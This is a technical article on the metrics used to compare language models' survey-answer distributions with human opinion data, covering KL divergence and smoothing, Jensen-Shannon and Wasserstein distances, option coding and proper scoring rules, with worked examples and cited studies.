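Model C's answers are the same in every row. With a smoothing amount of 0.01, it scores better than model B (0.167) and model A (0.347), but with 0.0001 it scores worse than both. Smoothing A and B as well doesn't change this, because they have no zeros and their scores barely move (to 0.323 for A and 0.164 for B with the largest amount).

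Once the added amount is small, making it ten times smaller raises the score by about 0.23 nats, which is the human share of the missing option (0.10) times the natural logarithm of 10. The score rises without limit as the amount shrinks, so however small an amount the researcher picks, the score still depends on that choice.

Published studies use very different numbers. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), which compares the principles a model states with the ones its choices reveal, adds 0.001 to the second distribution only, without rescaling it to sum to 1. The result is not quite a KL divergence, since two identical distributions can score slightly below zero. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* uses 0.0000001 and repeats the calculation with values ten times larger and smaller. For model C, those three values, from largest to smallest, would give 1.06, 1.29 and 1.52.

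*Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories* (2026) adds one billionth to the number of answers for each option, rather than to the share, so the effect depends on how many answers there are. Model C's KL divergence would be 2.21 if its shares came from 100 answers and 2.44 if the same shares came from 1,000. Collecting more data would therefore make the model look worse even if its shares stayed the same.

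How much a zero-probability option distorts a study's overall result depends on how the study combines its questions. *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories* takes the mean over all questions and survey rounds. If 19 questions had a divergence of 0.05 and one had 2.21, the mean would be 0.158, three times the typical value. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* takes the median, which doesn't depend on how large the largest values are. It found that training on survey data lowered the median KL divergence in all 12 combinations of model and survey. The medians of total variation and Jensen-Shannon divergence, which don't need smoothing, also fell in all 12, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the number added in smoothing.

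It is better to choose the amount to add based on what the zero shows about the option's true probability. If a model never picks an option in 30 answers, that probability could still be fairly high. An option with a 10% probability would be absent from all 30 answers about 4% of the time. Replacing the zero with one billionth therefore treats the option as much rarer than 30 answers can show. Adding one answer to each of the four options would give the missing one a share of 1/34, or 2.9%, which is a more plausible estimate.

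A model that states "0%" for an option has made a forecast. If 10% of people chose that option, the forecast is wrong, and smoothing the zero understates the error.

### How Jensen-Shannon avoids the problem

Jensen-Shannon divergence needs no smoothing because it compares each distribution with the midpoint of the two. For "strongly disagree", the public's share is 0.10, model C's is 0 and the midpoint is 0.05. Because model C's share is 0, the public's share is twice the midpoint, however small that share is, and the base-2 logarithm of 2 is 1. The option therefore adds half of 0.10, or 0.05 bits, to the divergence. This is nearly all of model C's total of 0.052 bits.

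If a model never gives an answer that a share p of people chose, that answer adds p/2 bits to the Jensen-Shannon divergence. An answer that only the model gives adds half of the model's share, so the divergence stays finite when either side has a zero. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) uses this measure partly for that reason when comparing models with respondents to the American National Election Studies. It notes that a model often gives no share to an answer people chose when the number of answers is limited.

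Jensen-Shannon distance avoids infinite values, but it barely distinguishes very small probabilities from zeros. If model C gave "strongly disagree" one answer in 10,000 instead of none, its distance would fall only from 0.229 to 0.228. For many purposes this is an advantage, since nobody planning a survey would care about the difference. But the measure also penalizes a model only slightly for treating a minority's view as nearly impossible. Leaving out a view held by 2% of people adds just 0.01 bits to the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

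*A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) found that models' answers to a survey of security experts looked well aligned with the experts' answers under Jensen-Shannon divergence, but for most models the alignment dropped sharply under a score based on chi-square divergence. Chi-square divergence squares each difference in share and divides it by the share in one of the distributions, so errors on rare answers can count heavily. The study concludes that Jensen-Shannon can hide a model's failure to reproduce the actual percentages. This is plausible, but part of the drop could come from converting the divergence to a score, 1/(1 + χ²), which has its own scale. The size of the drop therefore does not show how much Jensen-Shannon missed.

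### The case for KL divergence

KL divergence has a practical meaning when a model's shares serve as a forecast of what people will answer. Suppose the forecast gives a respondent's actual answer a probability of q. The log loss for that respondent is −ln q, which is small if the model considered the answer likely and large if it did not. The average over all respondents is:

average log loss = −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ + KL(P||Q)

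The first part of the sum on the right is the entropy of the human answers, which measures how spread out they are. It is the lowest average log loss any forecast can achieve, since even someone who knows exactly what share of the public gives each answer cannot know what each person will say. In this example, the entropy is 1.280 nats. Model B's average log loss is 1.447 nats, so its KL divergence, which is the avoidable part of the loss, is 0.167 nats.

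The infinite value also reflects a specific error: model C predicts that nobody will strongly disagree. A single respondent who does proves that prediction wrong, however well C predicts everyone else's answers. If a researcher is using a model to find out which views exist in a population, ruling out a view held by one person in ten is a serious failure. The other measures rank C ahead of A and B because its errors are small in total, even though neither A nor B rules out any answer.

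Log loss is also a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecast gets the best expected score by stating the true shares. It can be calculated from one respondent at a time, without first working out the reference distribution. Total variation calculated this way, with each person's answer treated as 100% of the distribution, can favor a less accurate forecast. A forecast with the public's exact shares would average 0.70, while a forecast that everyone will strongly agree would average 0.60, a better score, even though 60% of people chose something else.

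Other proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score, avoid infinite values. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the forecast and the person's answer. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports it alongside log loss for forecasts that models state as percentages. The avoidable part of the average Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the forecast and actual shares, which is 0.015 for model C, 0.08 for model B and 0.18 for model A. Because the Brier score also rewards honest forecasts and stays finite when an option has zero probability, the case for log loss depends on wanting a severe penalty for ruling an answer out.

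### KL divergence as a training loss

The argument for KL divergence is stronger in training, which repeatedly adjusts a model to reduce a measure of error called the loss. Suh and colleagues built SubPOP, a dataset of 3,362 survey questions with answers from various American groups, and used 3,229 of them to fine-tune (further train) existing language models. They used KL divergence as the loss and put the human distribution first, because this direction penalises a model for giving too little probability to answers that people often choose.

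Zeros don't cause infinite values in this setup, because the human shares come first and the model's shares come directly from its token probabilities.

KL divergence also works well as a training loss when a model gives an answer almost no probability. Training changes the raw scores from which the model's probabilities are calculated. With KL divergence, the size of the gradient for an option's score equals the gap between the public's share and the model's. If 10% of people chose "strongly disagree" and the model gives it 0.01%, the gradient is 0.0999. With total variation or Wasserstein distance, the gradient for that score shrinks in proportion to the model's probability for the option, so training barely corrects a probability that is close to zero.

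The direction of KL divergence matters here too. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) cites the method of Suh and colleagues but writes its loss with the model's distribution first, though both losses are called "KL divergence". As written, that loss is infinite whenever nobody in a training group chose one of the options, because the model always gives that option some probability. It also penalizes a model less for giving a common answer too little probability, because the model's own probabilities weight the terms.

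Suh and colleagues trained with KL divergence but reported their main results using Wasserstein distance, because the options have an order. On OpinionQA, fine-tuning reduced Llama-2-7B's average Wasserstein distance from 0.173 to 0.106. The uniform baseline scored 0.178, so the model barely beat it before fine-tuning. On 133 questions from the General Social Survey, the distance fell from 0.206 to 0.121.

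They also tested whether training directly on Wasserstein distance would work better than training on KL divergence. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 90% of OpinionQA separately with each loss and tested both versions on the remaining 10%. The two versions reached similar Wasserstein distances, which was the measure the researchers cared about, but the one trained on Wasserstein distance had a higher KL divergence. KL divergence also works as a loss for questions whose options have no order. The test covered only one model and one dataset, so the two losses may not perform as similarly elsewhere.

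Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, used the same combination with a smaller model, the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. The loss was cross-entropy, which is the average log loss given above. It differs from KL divergence only by the entropy of the human answers, which training cannot change, so reducing one reduces the other by the same amount. Jo trained on 70% of the OpinionQA questions, used 15% to choose the best version of the model and tested it on the remaining 15%. The mean Wasserstein distance fell from 0.22 before training to 0.12 on the training questions and 0.13 on the test questions.

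Jo also tried temperature scaling, which makes a model's shares more even or more concentrated without changing their order. One setting for all questions, chosen to minimise Wasserstein distance, reduced the mean to 0.17. A separate setting for each question reduced it to 0.11, but finding those settings required knowing the human answers. The model trained with cross-entropy came close to 0.11 on questions it had never seen, although its training did not use Wasserstein distance.

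A loss and an evaluation measure can still rank models differently when neither model is perfect. Model B has a lower KL divergence than model A, for example, but a higher Wasserstein distance. Jo kept the version with the lowest loss on the validation questions, so another version from the same training run might have had a Wasserstein distance below 0.13.

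## What does Wasserstein distance gain from the order of the options, and what does it reward?

Santurkar and colleagues argue for Wasserstein distance using a question with four options that run from "A great deal" to "Not at all". Suppose every respondent answers "A great deal", while one model always answers "A fair amount", the second option, and another always answers "Not at all", the last. The first model is slightly wrong and the second is as wrong as possible. Yet for both models, total variation and Jensen-Shannon distance in base 2 are 1 and KL divergence is infinite, because neither model ever gives the respondents' answer.

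The normalised Wasserstein distance is 0.333 for the model that answers "A fair amount" and 1 for the model that answers "Not at all", so their alignment scores on this question would be 0.667 and 0. Santurkar and colleagues conclude that measures which ignore the order can give misleading estimates of disagreement. They number the options 1, 2, 3 and so on to calculate the distance, so each step between adjacent options counts the same.

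The example is extreme because neither model shares any answers with the public. When the distributions overlap, as they usually do in surveys, the other three measures can distinguish a good model from a bad one, even though they ignore distance along the scale.

### Shuffling the options

Total variation, KL divergence and Jensen-Shannon divergence compare the public's share of each option with the model's share of the same option, then add up the results, so reordering the options doesn't change the distance. Cha (2007), in *Comprehensive Survey on Distance/Similarity Measures between Probability Density Functions*, calls this the "shuffling invariant property" and notes that every measure in the survey has it.

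Models A and B from the earlier example illustrate this. The public's distribution, H, is 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Model A gives 0.10, 0.60, 0.20 and 0.10, and model B gives 0.20, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.30. If we list the options in a senseless order ("strongly agree", "strongly disagree", "agree", "disagree"), each option keeps its shares.

| Measure | A, usual order | A, shuffled | B, usual order | B, shuffled |
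|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| KL divergence, public first, in nats | 0.347 | 0.347 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance, base 2 | 0.326 | 0.326 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Normalised Wasserstein distance | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.067 |

Only the Wasserstein distances change, which reverses the ranking. Model B's misplaced answers now move one step, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", while Model A's move two steps, from "agree" to "strongly agree".

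Reversing the whole scale leaves the Wasserstein distance unchanged, so a researcher can put either the agreeing or the disagreeing end first in the calculation. But the order in which the options are shown to a model can change its answers.

### How much difference does order make in practice?

Some evidence comes from ordinal quantification, where a program estimates what share of a set of items falls into each of several ordered classes. For example, it might estimate what share of tweets on a topic are highly negative, negative, neutral, positive or highly positive. Researchers in this field call the Wasserstein distance the match distance, and *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation* (2025) describes it as their standard measure.

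Sakai (2022), in *On Variants of Root Normalised Order-aware Divergence*, compared how different measures rank the systems entered in eight such tasks. Across all eight, Sakai found that the Wasserstein rankings were distinct from those of the measures that ignore order. But in two contests to estimate the sentiment of tweets, the two kinds of measure ranked most pairs of systems the same way. The reported rank correlations imply that normalised Wasserstein distance and total variation disagreed about 2 of the 66 possible pairs among 12 systems in 2016, and about 5 of 91 among 14 systems in 2017. Total variation and Jensen-Shannon divergence, which both ignore order, disagreed about only one pair each time.

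Thakur, Agrawal and colleagues tested the choice of distance measure on customer reviews in *WARP*. Their system picks a small set of reviews for a language model to summarise, and tries to match the mix of opinions among all the reviewers. Sentiment has seven levels, so Wasserstein distance counts confusing the two ends six times as heavily as a one-step error.

When Thakur and colleagues replaced Jensen-Shannon divergence with Wasserstein distance in an otherwise identical procedure, the average Wasserstein error fell from 3.00 to 2.76 for hotels and from 4.54 to 4.14 for cars, on a scale 60 units long. The gain is modest, and the test favours Wasserstein distance because they used it both to select the reviews and to score the result. They also had a language model compare the finished summaries with those from ordinary retrieval. The Wasserstein version won 7 percentage points more of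 its decided comparisons than the Jensen-Shannon version did. This test isn't circular in the same way, though it relies on a single judge.

Other measures also take the order of the options into account. In Sakai's tests, the ordinal measure whose rankings held up best when the test data changed was one of Sakai's own, root normalised order-aware divergence. It squares the error in each option's share and weights it by how far that option is from the others. It gives 0.274 for model A and 0.200 for model B, so it puts B closer, unlike Wasserstein distance. Its weights depend on where the errors are on the scale, not on how far a surplus of answers is from the shortage it should fill, which is what Wasserstein distance measures.

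### Which single answer scores best?

Some language models put nearly all their probability on one option, as text-davinci-003 did in the OpinionQA tests. The table shows how a model that always gives the same answer would score against H.

| The model always answers | Normalised Wasserstein distance | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 0.333 | 0.60 | 0.629 |
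| Agree | 0.267 | 0.70 | 0.702 |
| Disagree | 0.400 | 0.80 | 0.781 |
| Strongly disagree | 0.667 | 0.90 | 0.871 |

The best single answer under total variation and Jensen-Shannon distance is "strongly agree", the most common answer (the mode). For a model that always gives the same answer, total variation is 1 minus the share of the public that chose that answer. Jensen-Shannon distance also depends only on that share, and falls as the share rises.

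Under Wasserstein distance the best single answer is "agree", because it is the median, the option at which the cumulative share reaches one half. Changing the answer by one step lowers the average distance only if it brings the model closer to more than half the public. If a model that always answers "strongly agree" switches to "agree", it moves one step closer to the 60% of people who chose "agree" or something further down, and one step further from the 40% who chose "strongly agree". The average distance falls from 1.00 to 0.80 steps. Moving on to "disagree" brings the model closer to only 30% of people and takes it further from 70%, so the distance rises to 1.20.

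The mode is better for a researcher who wants a single answer that matches as many people's answers as possible, while the median is better for one who wants an answer that is off by as few steps as possible on average.

Neither answer scores well, though. Always answering "agree" gives a normalised Wasserstein distance of 0.267, worse than model A's 0.10 and model B's 0.20. In OpinionQA, text-davinci-003 scored below several older models that spread their answers more widely. When the comparison is with the whole public, Wasserstein distance doesn't reward a model for always giving the same answer, but the penalty is smaller for some answers than for others.

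### A polarised public

Rewarding the median answer can look odd when people hold opposite views. Suppose 45% of the public strongly agree, 5% agree, 5% disagree and 45% strongly disagree. A model that always answers "strongly agree" has a normalised Wasserstein distance of 0.500, and one that always answers "agree" has 0.467. The second model scores better, although only 5% of people hold that view, because "agree" is at most two steps from anyone's answer, while "strongly agree" is three steps from the answer of nearly half the public. Total variation is lower for "strongly agree", at 0.55 compared with 0.95 for "agree".

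This case may matter little because scores of 0.467 and 0.500 are both poor, but the same tendency can also affect models that do spread their answers.

| Option | Polarised public | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| Agree | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Disagree | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Strongly disagree | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| **Normalised Wasserstein distance** | | 0.267 | 0.300 |
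| **Total variation** | | 0.80 | 0.30 |

Model D's answers show a public in which hardly anyone feels strongly. Model E's answers keep the two opposed camps but make one five times as large as the other. Model D is slightly closer by Wasserstein distance, even though 80% of its answers would have to change.

The cumulative shares explain this. Both the public and model D split evenly between agreeing and disagreeing, so model D has no error at the middle cut, but it is off by 40 points at each of the outer two. Model E is off by 30 points at all three. A newspaper that only wants to know whether a majority agrees would do better with model D, since model E would report 80% agreement. Someone studying polarisation would have good reason to prefer model E, but wouldn't see that from the Wasserstein score alone.

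### Scoring against one respondent at a time

Sometimes a researcher has only one person's answer to compare with the model's, rather than the shares of a whole population. This happens, for example, when a prompt describes a particular respondent and the model gives probabilities for that person's answer. The researcher could treat the person's answer as a distribution with 100% on one option, calculate its Wasserstein distance from the model's probabilities, and average the distances over everyone in the survey.

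This change rewards a model for understating how much people differ. The table compares two models that have no information about individual respondents. One gives the public's exact shares, H, for every respondent, and the other always answers "agree". The distances are in steps and are not normalised.

| Respondent's answer | Share of the public | Distance for the model that gives H | Distance for the model that always answers "agree" |
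|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Agree | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Disagree | 0.20 | 1.20 | 1 |
| Strongly disagree | 0.10 | 2.00 | 2 |
| **Average over the public** | | **1.08** | **0.80** |

The model with the correct shares gets the worse score. No model that gives everyone the same spread of answers can score better than one that always gives the best single answer. The distance to one person's answer is the average number of steps between that answer and the model's answers. A model that spreads its answers therefore gets a weighted average of the scores for always choosing each option, which can't be lower than the lowest of those scores.

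This fault means that the score, unlike log loss, is not what statisticians call proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, note a similar failure in a related score that uses squared distances, where a forecaster does best by reporting the mean as a certainty.

Total variation has the same problem, as the earlier example of single respondents showed. Gneiting and Raftery cite a condition from the statistician Leonard Savage that explains why. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the first has probability p in one distribution and q in the other. Any symmetric measure that comes from a proper score must then be proportional to (p − q)². Total variation and Wasserstein distance both equal |p − q|, so neither comes from a proper score.

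Jensen-Shannon divergence also fails when it is averaged over single respondents. If 90% of people answer yes, a model that gives yes a 90% probability matches the population but has an average divergence of 0.123, which is worse than the 0.10 for a model that always says yes.

Small groups of respondents cause a milder version of the same problem. In *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models*, Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl (2013) compared a model's distribution with a limited number of observations. In their example, the true values spread evenly between 0 and 1. With one observation, a model that always predicts the midpoint has an expected Wasserstein distance of 1/4, compared with 1/3 for a model with the true distribution. With more observations, they gave the false model one evenly spaced value per observation, and it still did better than the true distribution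 in simulations with up to 25 observations. They conclude that the measure encourages models with too little spread.

Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues (2017), in *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients*, found that measuring Wasserstein distance against a small sample can mislead training as well as evaluation. They considered a question with two possible outcomes. With one observation at a time, training on this distance drives a model to a probability of 0% or 100%, whatever the true share is. With five observations and a true share of 90%, it still drives the model to 100%, because that answer has an expected distance of 0.10, compared with 0.118 for the correct answer of 90%. With six observations and a true share of 60%, the best-scoring answer is 66.7%.

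In each case the best-scoring value is the median of the shares that such small samples produce. The mean of those shares would be the true share, but the median can differ from it.

### Squaring the cumulative differences

A small change to the formula fixes this: square each difference in cumulative share before adding them up. For one respondent who chose option y, this gives the ranked probability score:

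RPS(Q, y) = Σ (Gᵢ − Eᵢ)²

Here Gᵢ is the model's cumulative share up to option i, and Eᵢ is 0 for options before y and 1 from y onwards. For a respondent who disagrees, Eᵢ is 0, 0 and 1 at the first three options, while H has cumulative shares of 0.40, 0.70 and 0.90. Lower scores are better, and the score here is 0.16 + 0.49 + 0.01 = 0.66.

Edward Epstein introduced the ranked probability score in a 1969 note in the *Journal of Applied Meteorology*, according to *Scoring Systems for Probabilistic Forecasts of Ranked Categories based on the RPS* (2014). *Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score* (2026) describes it as the Brier score applied to cumulative probabilities. Some users divide it by the number of options minus one so that it runs from 0 to 1, as *Pre-game paired-comparison modeling of professional League of Legends map outcomes*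 (2026) does. The figures below omit that division.

The model that gives H now has an average score of 0.54 over the public, and the model that always answers "agree" has 0.80, so the model with the correct shares scores better. Squaring the cumulative differences halves the first model's score from the Wasserstein calculation. The second model's score stays the same because its cumulative differences are all 0 or 1, and squaring doesn't change those.

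Gneiting and Raftery give a second formula for the ranked probability score that shows where the reduction comes from. The score equals the average distance between the model's answers and the respondent's, minus half the average distance between two independent answers from the model. The average distance between two answers drawn from H is 1.08 steps, so the model that gives H scores 1.08 − 0.54 = 0.54. A model that always gives the same answer has no distance between its own answers, so nothing is deducted. Subtracting exactly half makes the true shares the best possible report, so a model can't improve its score by exaggerating its spread either.

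The ranked probability score also takes the order of the options into account, as Wasserstein distance does. Forecasters call it "sensitive to distance" because it gets worse when probability moves further from the answer that occurred. *Inducing Honest Reporting Without Observing Outcomes* (2013) uses it for that reason in a scheme that rewards peer reviewers for honest ratings. The Brier score and log loss don't have this property because shuffling the options doesn't affect either of them, as *Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers* (2023) points out.

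For two whole distributions, the corresponding measure is the sum of the squared differences in cumulative share:

C(P, Q) = Σ (Fᵢ − Gᵢ)²

Bellemare and colleagues call it the Cramér distance, and Thorarinsdottir and colleagues call it the integrated quadratic distance. It is the avoidable part of the average ranked probability score. The model that always answers "agree" has an average score of 0.80 against the people in H. Of that, 0.54 is unavoidable without knowing something about each person, and the remaining 0.26 is the model's Cramér distance from H.

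The Cramér distance from H is 0.09 for model A and 0.12 for model B, so A is closer, as it is under Wasserstein distance. The Brier score is also proper, but it ranks B above A. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (2019), which argues against the ranked probability score, points out that proper scores agree on the perfect forecast but often rank imperfect ones differently.

Always giving the median answer still earns a lower distance when the gaps are squared. Against the polarised public, always answering "agree" has a Cramér distance of 0.655, compared with 0.755 for "strongly agree". Squaring also makes large gaps count for more than small ones, which reverses the order of models D and E. Model D has two gaps of 40 points and a distance of 0.32, while model E has three gaps of 30 points and a distance of 0.27.

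Bellemare and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the year of a song, from 1922 to 2011, as a distribution over years. Training on the Cramér distance gave more accurate predictions than training on KL divergence or on Wasserstein distance estimated from samples. It also gave the lowest Wasserstein error, even compared with training on Wasserstein distance itself. They call the Cramér distance "strictly superior" for machine learning, but their case against Wasserstein distance depends on learning from small samples.

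### Does this affect scores against a whole population?

In OpinionQA's defense, its scores compare a model's shares with those of a whole population or demographic group, not with one person's answer at a time. Measured against the full reference distribution, a model that gives H exactly has a Wasserstein distance of 0, while one that always answers "agree" is 0.80 steps away, so hiding disagreement doesn't improve the score.

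Two mathematical results support this reply. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues show that Wasserstein distance is "asymptotically proper", meaning that any advantage a false distribution has over the true one disappears as the number of observations grows. Bellemare and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the training signal from samples also approaches the correct one as the sample grows. Suh and colleagues trained a model on Wasserstein distance without obvious harm, which is consistent with these results because they used the answer shares of whole groups.

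With polls of the size that OpinionQA uses, misstating the public's views as a whole would barely improve a model's expected score. At each cut in the scale, a model gets the best expected score by reporting the median of the cumulative shares that random samples would show. The median number of people on one side of the cut differs from the expected number by less than one, so with 1,000 respondents of equal weight, the best-scoring share is within 0.1 percentage points of the true one.

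With 15 respondents, the gap can reach several points. Suppose 4% of a small group strongly disagree with a statement. A random sample of 15 has a 54% chance of containing none of them, so a model gets its best expected Wasserstein score by giving "strongly disagree" zero probability. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues advise ranking models with a measure that is proper for any number of observations, since it can be hard to tell whether a sample is large enough. This is a reason to use the Cramér distance for small demographic groups.

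When the human data are single answers, a researcher can also pool them before scoring. The share the model gives each option is averaged over all the respondents it was asked about, then compared with the share of those respondents who chose that option. Pooling removes the reward for always giving the median answer. However, a model could still get a perfect score if it assigned the right number of people to each option but chose the wrong people. Averaging the ranked probability score over individual respondents would penalise that mistake.

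## What if the options are unevenly spaced or have no order?

To calculate a Wasserstein distance, a researcher has to give each option a number, but a survey question only puts its options in order. "Agree" comes between "strongly agree" and "disagree", and the question doesn't show whether it is equally far from both. The Wasserstein distances so far used the codes 1, 2, 3 and 4 for a four-option question, which makes every step equal. Other codes can change which model is closer to the public.

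### How the spacing can change the ranking

The table compares model A, from the earlier examples, with a new model, F.

| Option | People (H) | Model A | Model F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Agree | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Disagree | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Strongly disagree | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Compared with people's answers, Model A shifts 30% of responses from "strongly agree" to "agree", and Model F shifts 20% from "agree" to "disagree". Each shift is one step, so with evenly spaced codes the normalised Wasserstein distance is 0.30/3 = 0.10 for A and 0.20/3 = 0.067 for F.

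However, model A is only wrong about how strongly people agree, while model F puts people on the wrong side of the question. A researcher who considers model F's mistake worse could use the codes 1, 2, 4 and 5, which double the gap between "agree" and "disagree". The scale is then four units long, so model A's distance is 0.30 × 1/4 = 0.075 and model F's is 0.20 × 2/4 = 0.10, which makes model A closer.

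Like *ChronoCulture*, *Regression models for ordinal compositional data* (2026) multiplies each absolute difference in cumulative share (cᵢ) by the gap between the neighbouring options (dᵢ):

W = Σ dᵢcᵢ

Dividing by the sum of the gaps gives the normalised form. If the two outer gaps are equal, model A is closer once the middle gap is more than 1.5 times as wide as either. Total variation, KL divergence and Jensen-Shannon distance don't use codes, and model F is closer under all three.

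Some rankings don't depend on the spacing. Model C, which never answers "strongly disagree", is off by 5, 10 and 10 percentage points at the three places where the scale can be cut in two, while Model B is off by 20 points at each. Because C is closer at every cut, it ranks above B whatever the gaps are. A's ranking above B could change only if the gap between "strongly agree" and "agree" took up more than two-thirds of the whole scale.

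The largest error at any cut is called the Kolmogorov distance. It depends on the options' order but needs no codes, and the normalised Wasserstein distance never exceeds it, however the options are spaced. *The Effect of Age at Arrival* (2026), which compares immigrants' attitudes to gender roles with those of native-born people, uses it to check results based on total variation. The paper shows that the Kolmogorov distance is the largest difference in average score between two groups that any codes between 0 and 1 could produce, provided the codes keep the options in order. Total variation is the largest difference when the codes can ignore the order.

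The Kolmogorov distance is 0.30 for model A and 0.20 for both B and F, even though B is off by 20 points at all three cuts and F at only one. Using this distance avoids having to choose codes for the options, but it loses most of the information about how far answers have to move.

### How OpinionQA numbers its options

Santurkar and colleagues number the options in the order Pew lists them, except that a neutral option at the end of the list, such as "neither" or "about the same", gets the average of the other options' numbers. For example, if the options are "very good", "very bad" and "neither good nor bad", they are numbered 1, 2 and 1.5.

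The exception makes sense for many questions. One asks whether technology companies have "too much power and influence", "not enough power and influence" or "about the right amount". Numbering these 1, 2 and 3 in that order would put "too much" closer to "not enough" than to "about the right amount".

The rule works badly when the other options are unbalanced. Another question asks whether economic conditions are helping or hurting white people. Santurkar and colleagues list its options as "Helping a lot", "Helping a little", "Hurting a lot" and "Neither helping nor hurting". The codes of the first three are 1, 2 and 3, so "neither" gets their average, 2, which is also the code for "helping a little". If everyone answered "neither" and a model always answered "helping a little", the Wasserstein distance would be zero. If the list also included "hurting a little", "neither" would get 2.5,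 a code no other option has.

The scores also depend on where the neutral option appears. One question asks whether a decline in organised religion is good or bad for society. Its options are "very good", "somewhat good", "neither good nor bad", "somewhat bad" and "very bad", so the codes run from 1 to 5 with the neutral option at 3. A question that Elle reproduces, about the United States no longer having a white majority, offers much the same five answers but lists the neutral one last. Its first four options have the codes 1 to 4, and the neutral option has 2.5.

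Suppose everyone answers "somewhat good" and a model always answers "somewhat bad". The OpinionQA formula divides the distance between the answers by the number of options minus one, which is 4 for both questions. On the religion question the answers are two steps apart, so the normalised distance is 2/4 = 0.50. On the other question they are one step apart, so the same disagreement counts half as much, at 1/4 = 0.25.

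Part of the difference comes from the divisor. Santurkar and colleagues intend it to be the largest possible distance, but a neutral option at the end of the list increases the number of options without lengthening the scale. Codes that run from 1 to 4 are at most 3 apart, but the divisor is 4, so the formula as written can't give a distance above 0.75. With the options "very good", "very bad" and "neither", the limit is 0.50, so a model that always answers "very bad" when everyone answers "very good" would still get an alignment score of 0.50. Williams and colleagues avoid this by dividing by the difference between the highest and lowest codes, which would raise the earlier 0.25 to 0.333.

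It isn't clear how many OpinionQA questions have answer options with a real order. Santurkar and colleagues say that survey answers typically do. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026), which uses 158 of the dataset's questions about gender, describes only roughly 40% of answer sets as ordinal and others as weakly ordinal or purely categorical. It isn't clear whether that figure covers the whole dataset or only the gender questions, but either way it suggests that numbering options in listed order is a doubtful choice for many questions.

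### Are the steps equal?

On some scales the steps look unequal from the wording alone. An OpinionQA question asks how often people worry about their debts, with the options "every day", "almost every day", "sometimes", "rarely" and "never". "Almost every day" is surely closer to "every day" than to "sometimes". Agreement scales are harder to judge, and researchers have argued about them for decades.

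According to *Measuring religious morality using very limited poll responses* (2018), Rensis Likert, who introduced the scale in 1932, treated the total of a person's coded answers as a scale, but not the codes for a single item. *Linear classification methods for multivariate repeated measures data* (2023) says the prevailing opinion is that researchers may calculate means and standard deviations from scales made up of several items, but not from single Likert items. This doesn't help OpinionQA, which scores each question separately. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026), citing Liddell and Kruschke, rejects the practice even for averaged scales, because averaging answers that only have an order doesn't make them evenly spaced.

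*Ordinal Distributional Change and Conservative Transition Benchmarks* (2026) defends whole-number codes differently, by treating the difference between two codes as the number of thresholds between two answers, with every threshold given the same weight. "Strongly agree" and "disagree" are two apart because two thresholds separate them, whatever the words mean to people. The Wasserstein distance is then the average number of thresholds that answers have to cross.

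Counting thresholds makes the calculation meaningful without any claim about psychology, but the distance then depends on the questionnaire. If Pew added "slightly agree" and "slightly disagree" to a four-point scale, "agree" and "disagree" would be three thresholds apart instead of one. A researcher who wants the score to reflect how much people disagree still needs to know how respondents understand the scale.

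In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025, revised June 2026), Kaiser and Lepinteur asked 1,127 adults in the United States and Britain to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10, and then to show how far apart they had taken the numbers to be. Respondents did this by arranging sliders on a line, one for each number. The two end sliders were fixed, and the others started in random positions.

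The researchers measured unevenness as the standard deviation of the gaps divided by its largest possible value. Equal gaps score 0, and a scale whose whole length lies in one gap scores 1. Among the 883 people who passed the attention and comprehension checks, the average was 0.174 (95% confidence interval 0.161 to 0.187). This figure includes corrections for people who had meant to space the numbers equally and for people who hadn't moved the sliders far enough. Other ways of measuring the gaps gave similar results.

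Kaiser and Lepinteur conclude that people's use of the scale is "only mildly non-linear", though they reject exactly equal spacing. "Mildly" may be a slight understatement. On an 11-point scale, 0.174 means that the standard deviation of the gaps is about half the average gap, and leaving the sliders in their random positions would have produced an average of only about 0.3.

The same measure can show how fragile a ranking of models is. For scale, the codes 1, 2, 4 and 5 have an unevenness of 0.25. Models A and F tie when the middle gap is only 1.5 times as wide as each of the other two. That is an unevenness of 0.143, less than the average in the experiment. Reversing the order of A and B would take an unevenness of at least 0.50. The ranking of A and F is therefore unreliable, while the ranking of A and B looks safe.

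The 0.174 is only a rough guide, for two reasons. First, the experiment used a numbered scale for life satisfaction, and people may be more likely to think of equal steps when options are numbered than when they are labelled "agree" and "disagree". Second, the figure is an average of individual people's unevenness. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that people differ in largely idiosyncratic ways, so averaging everyone's gaps into one scale would cancel out some of the unevenness.

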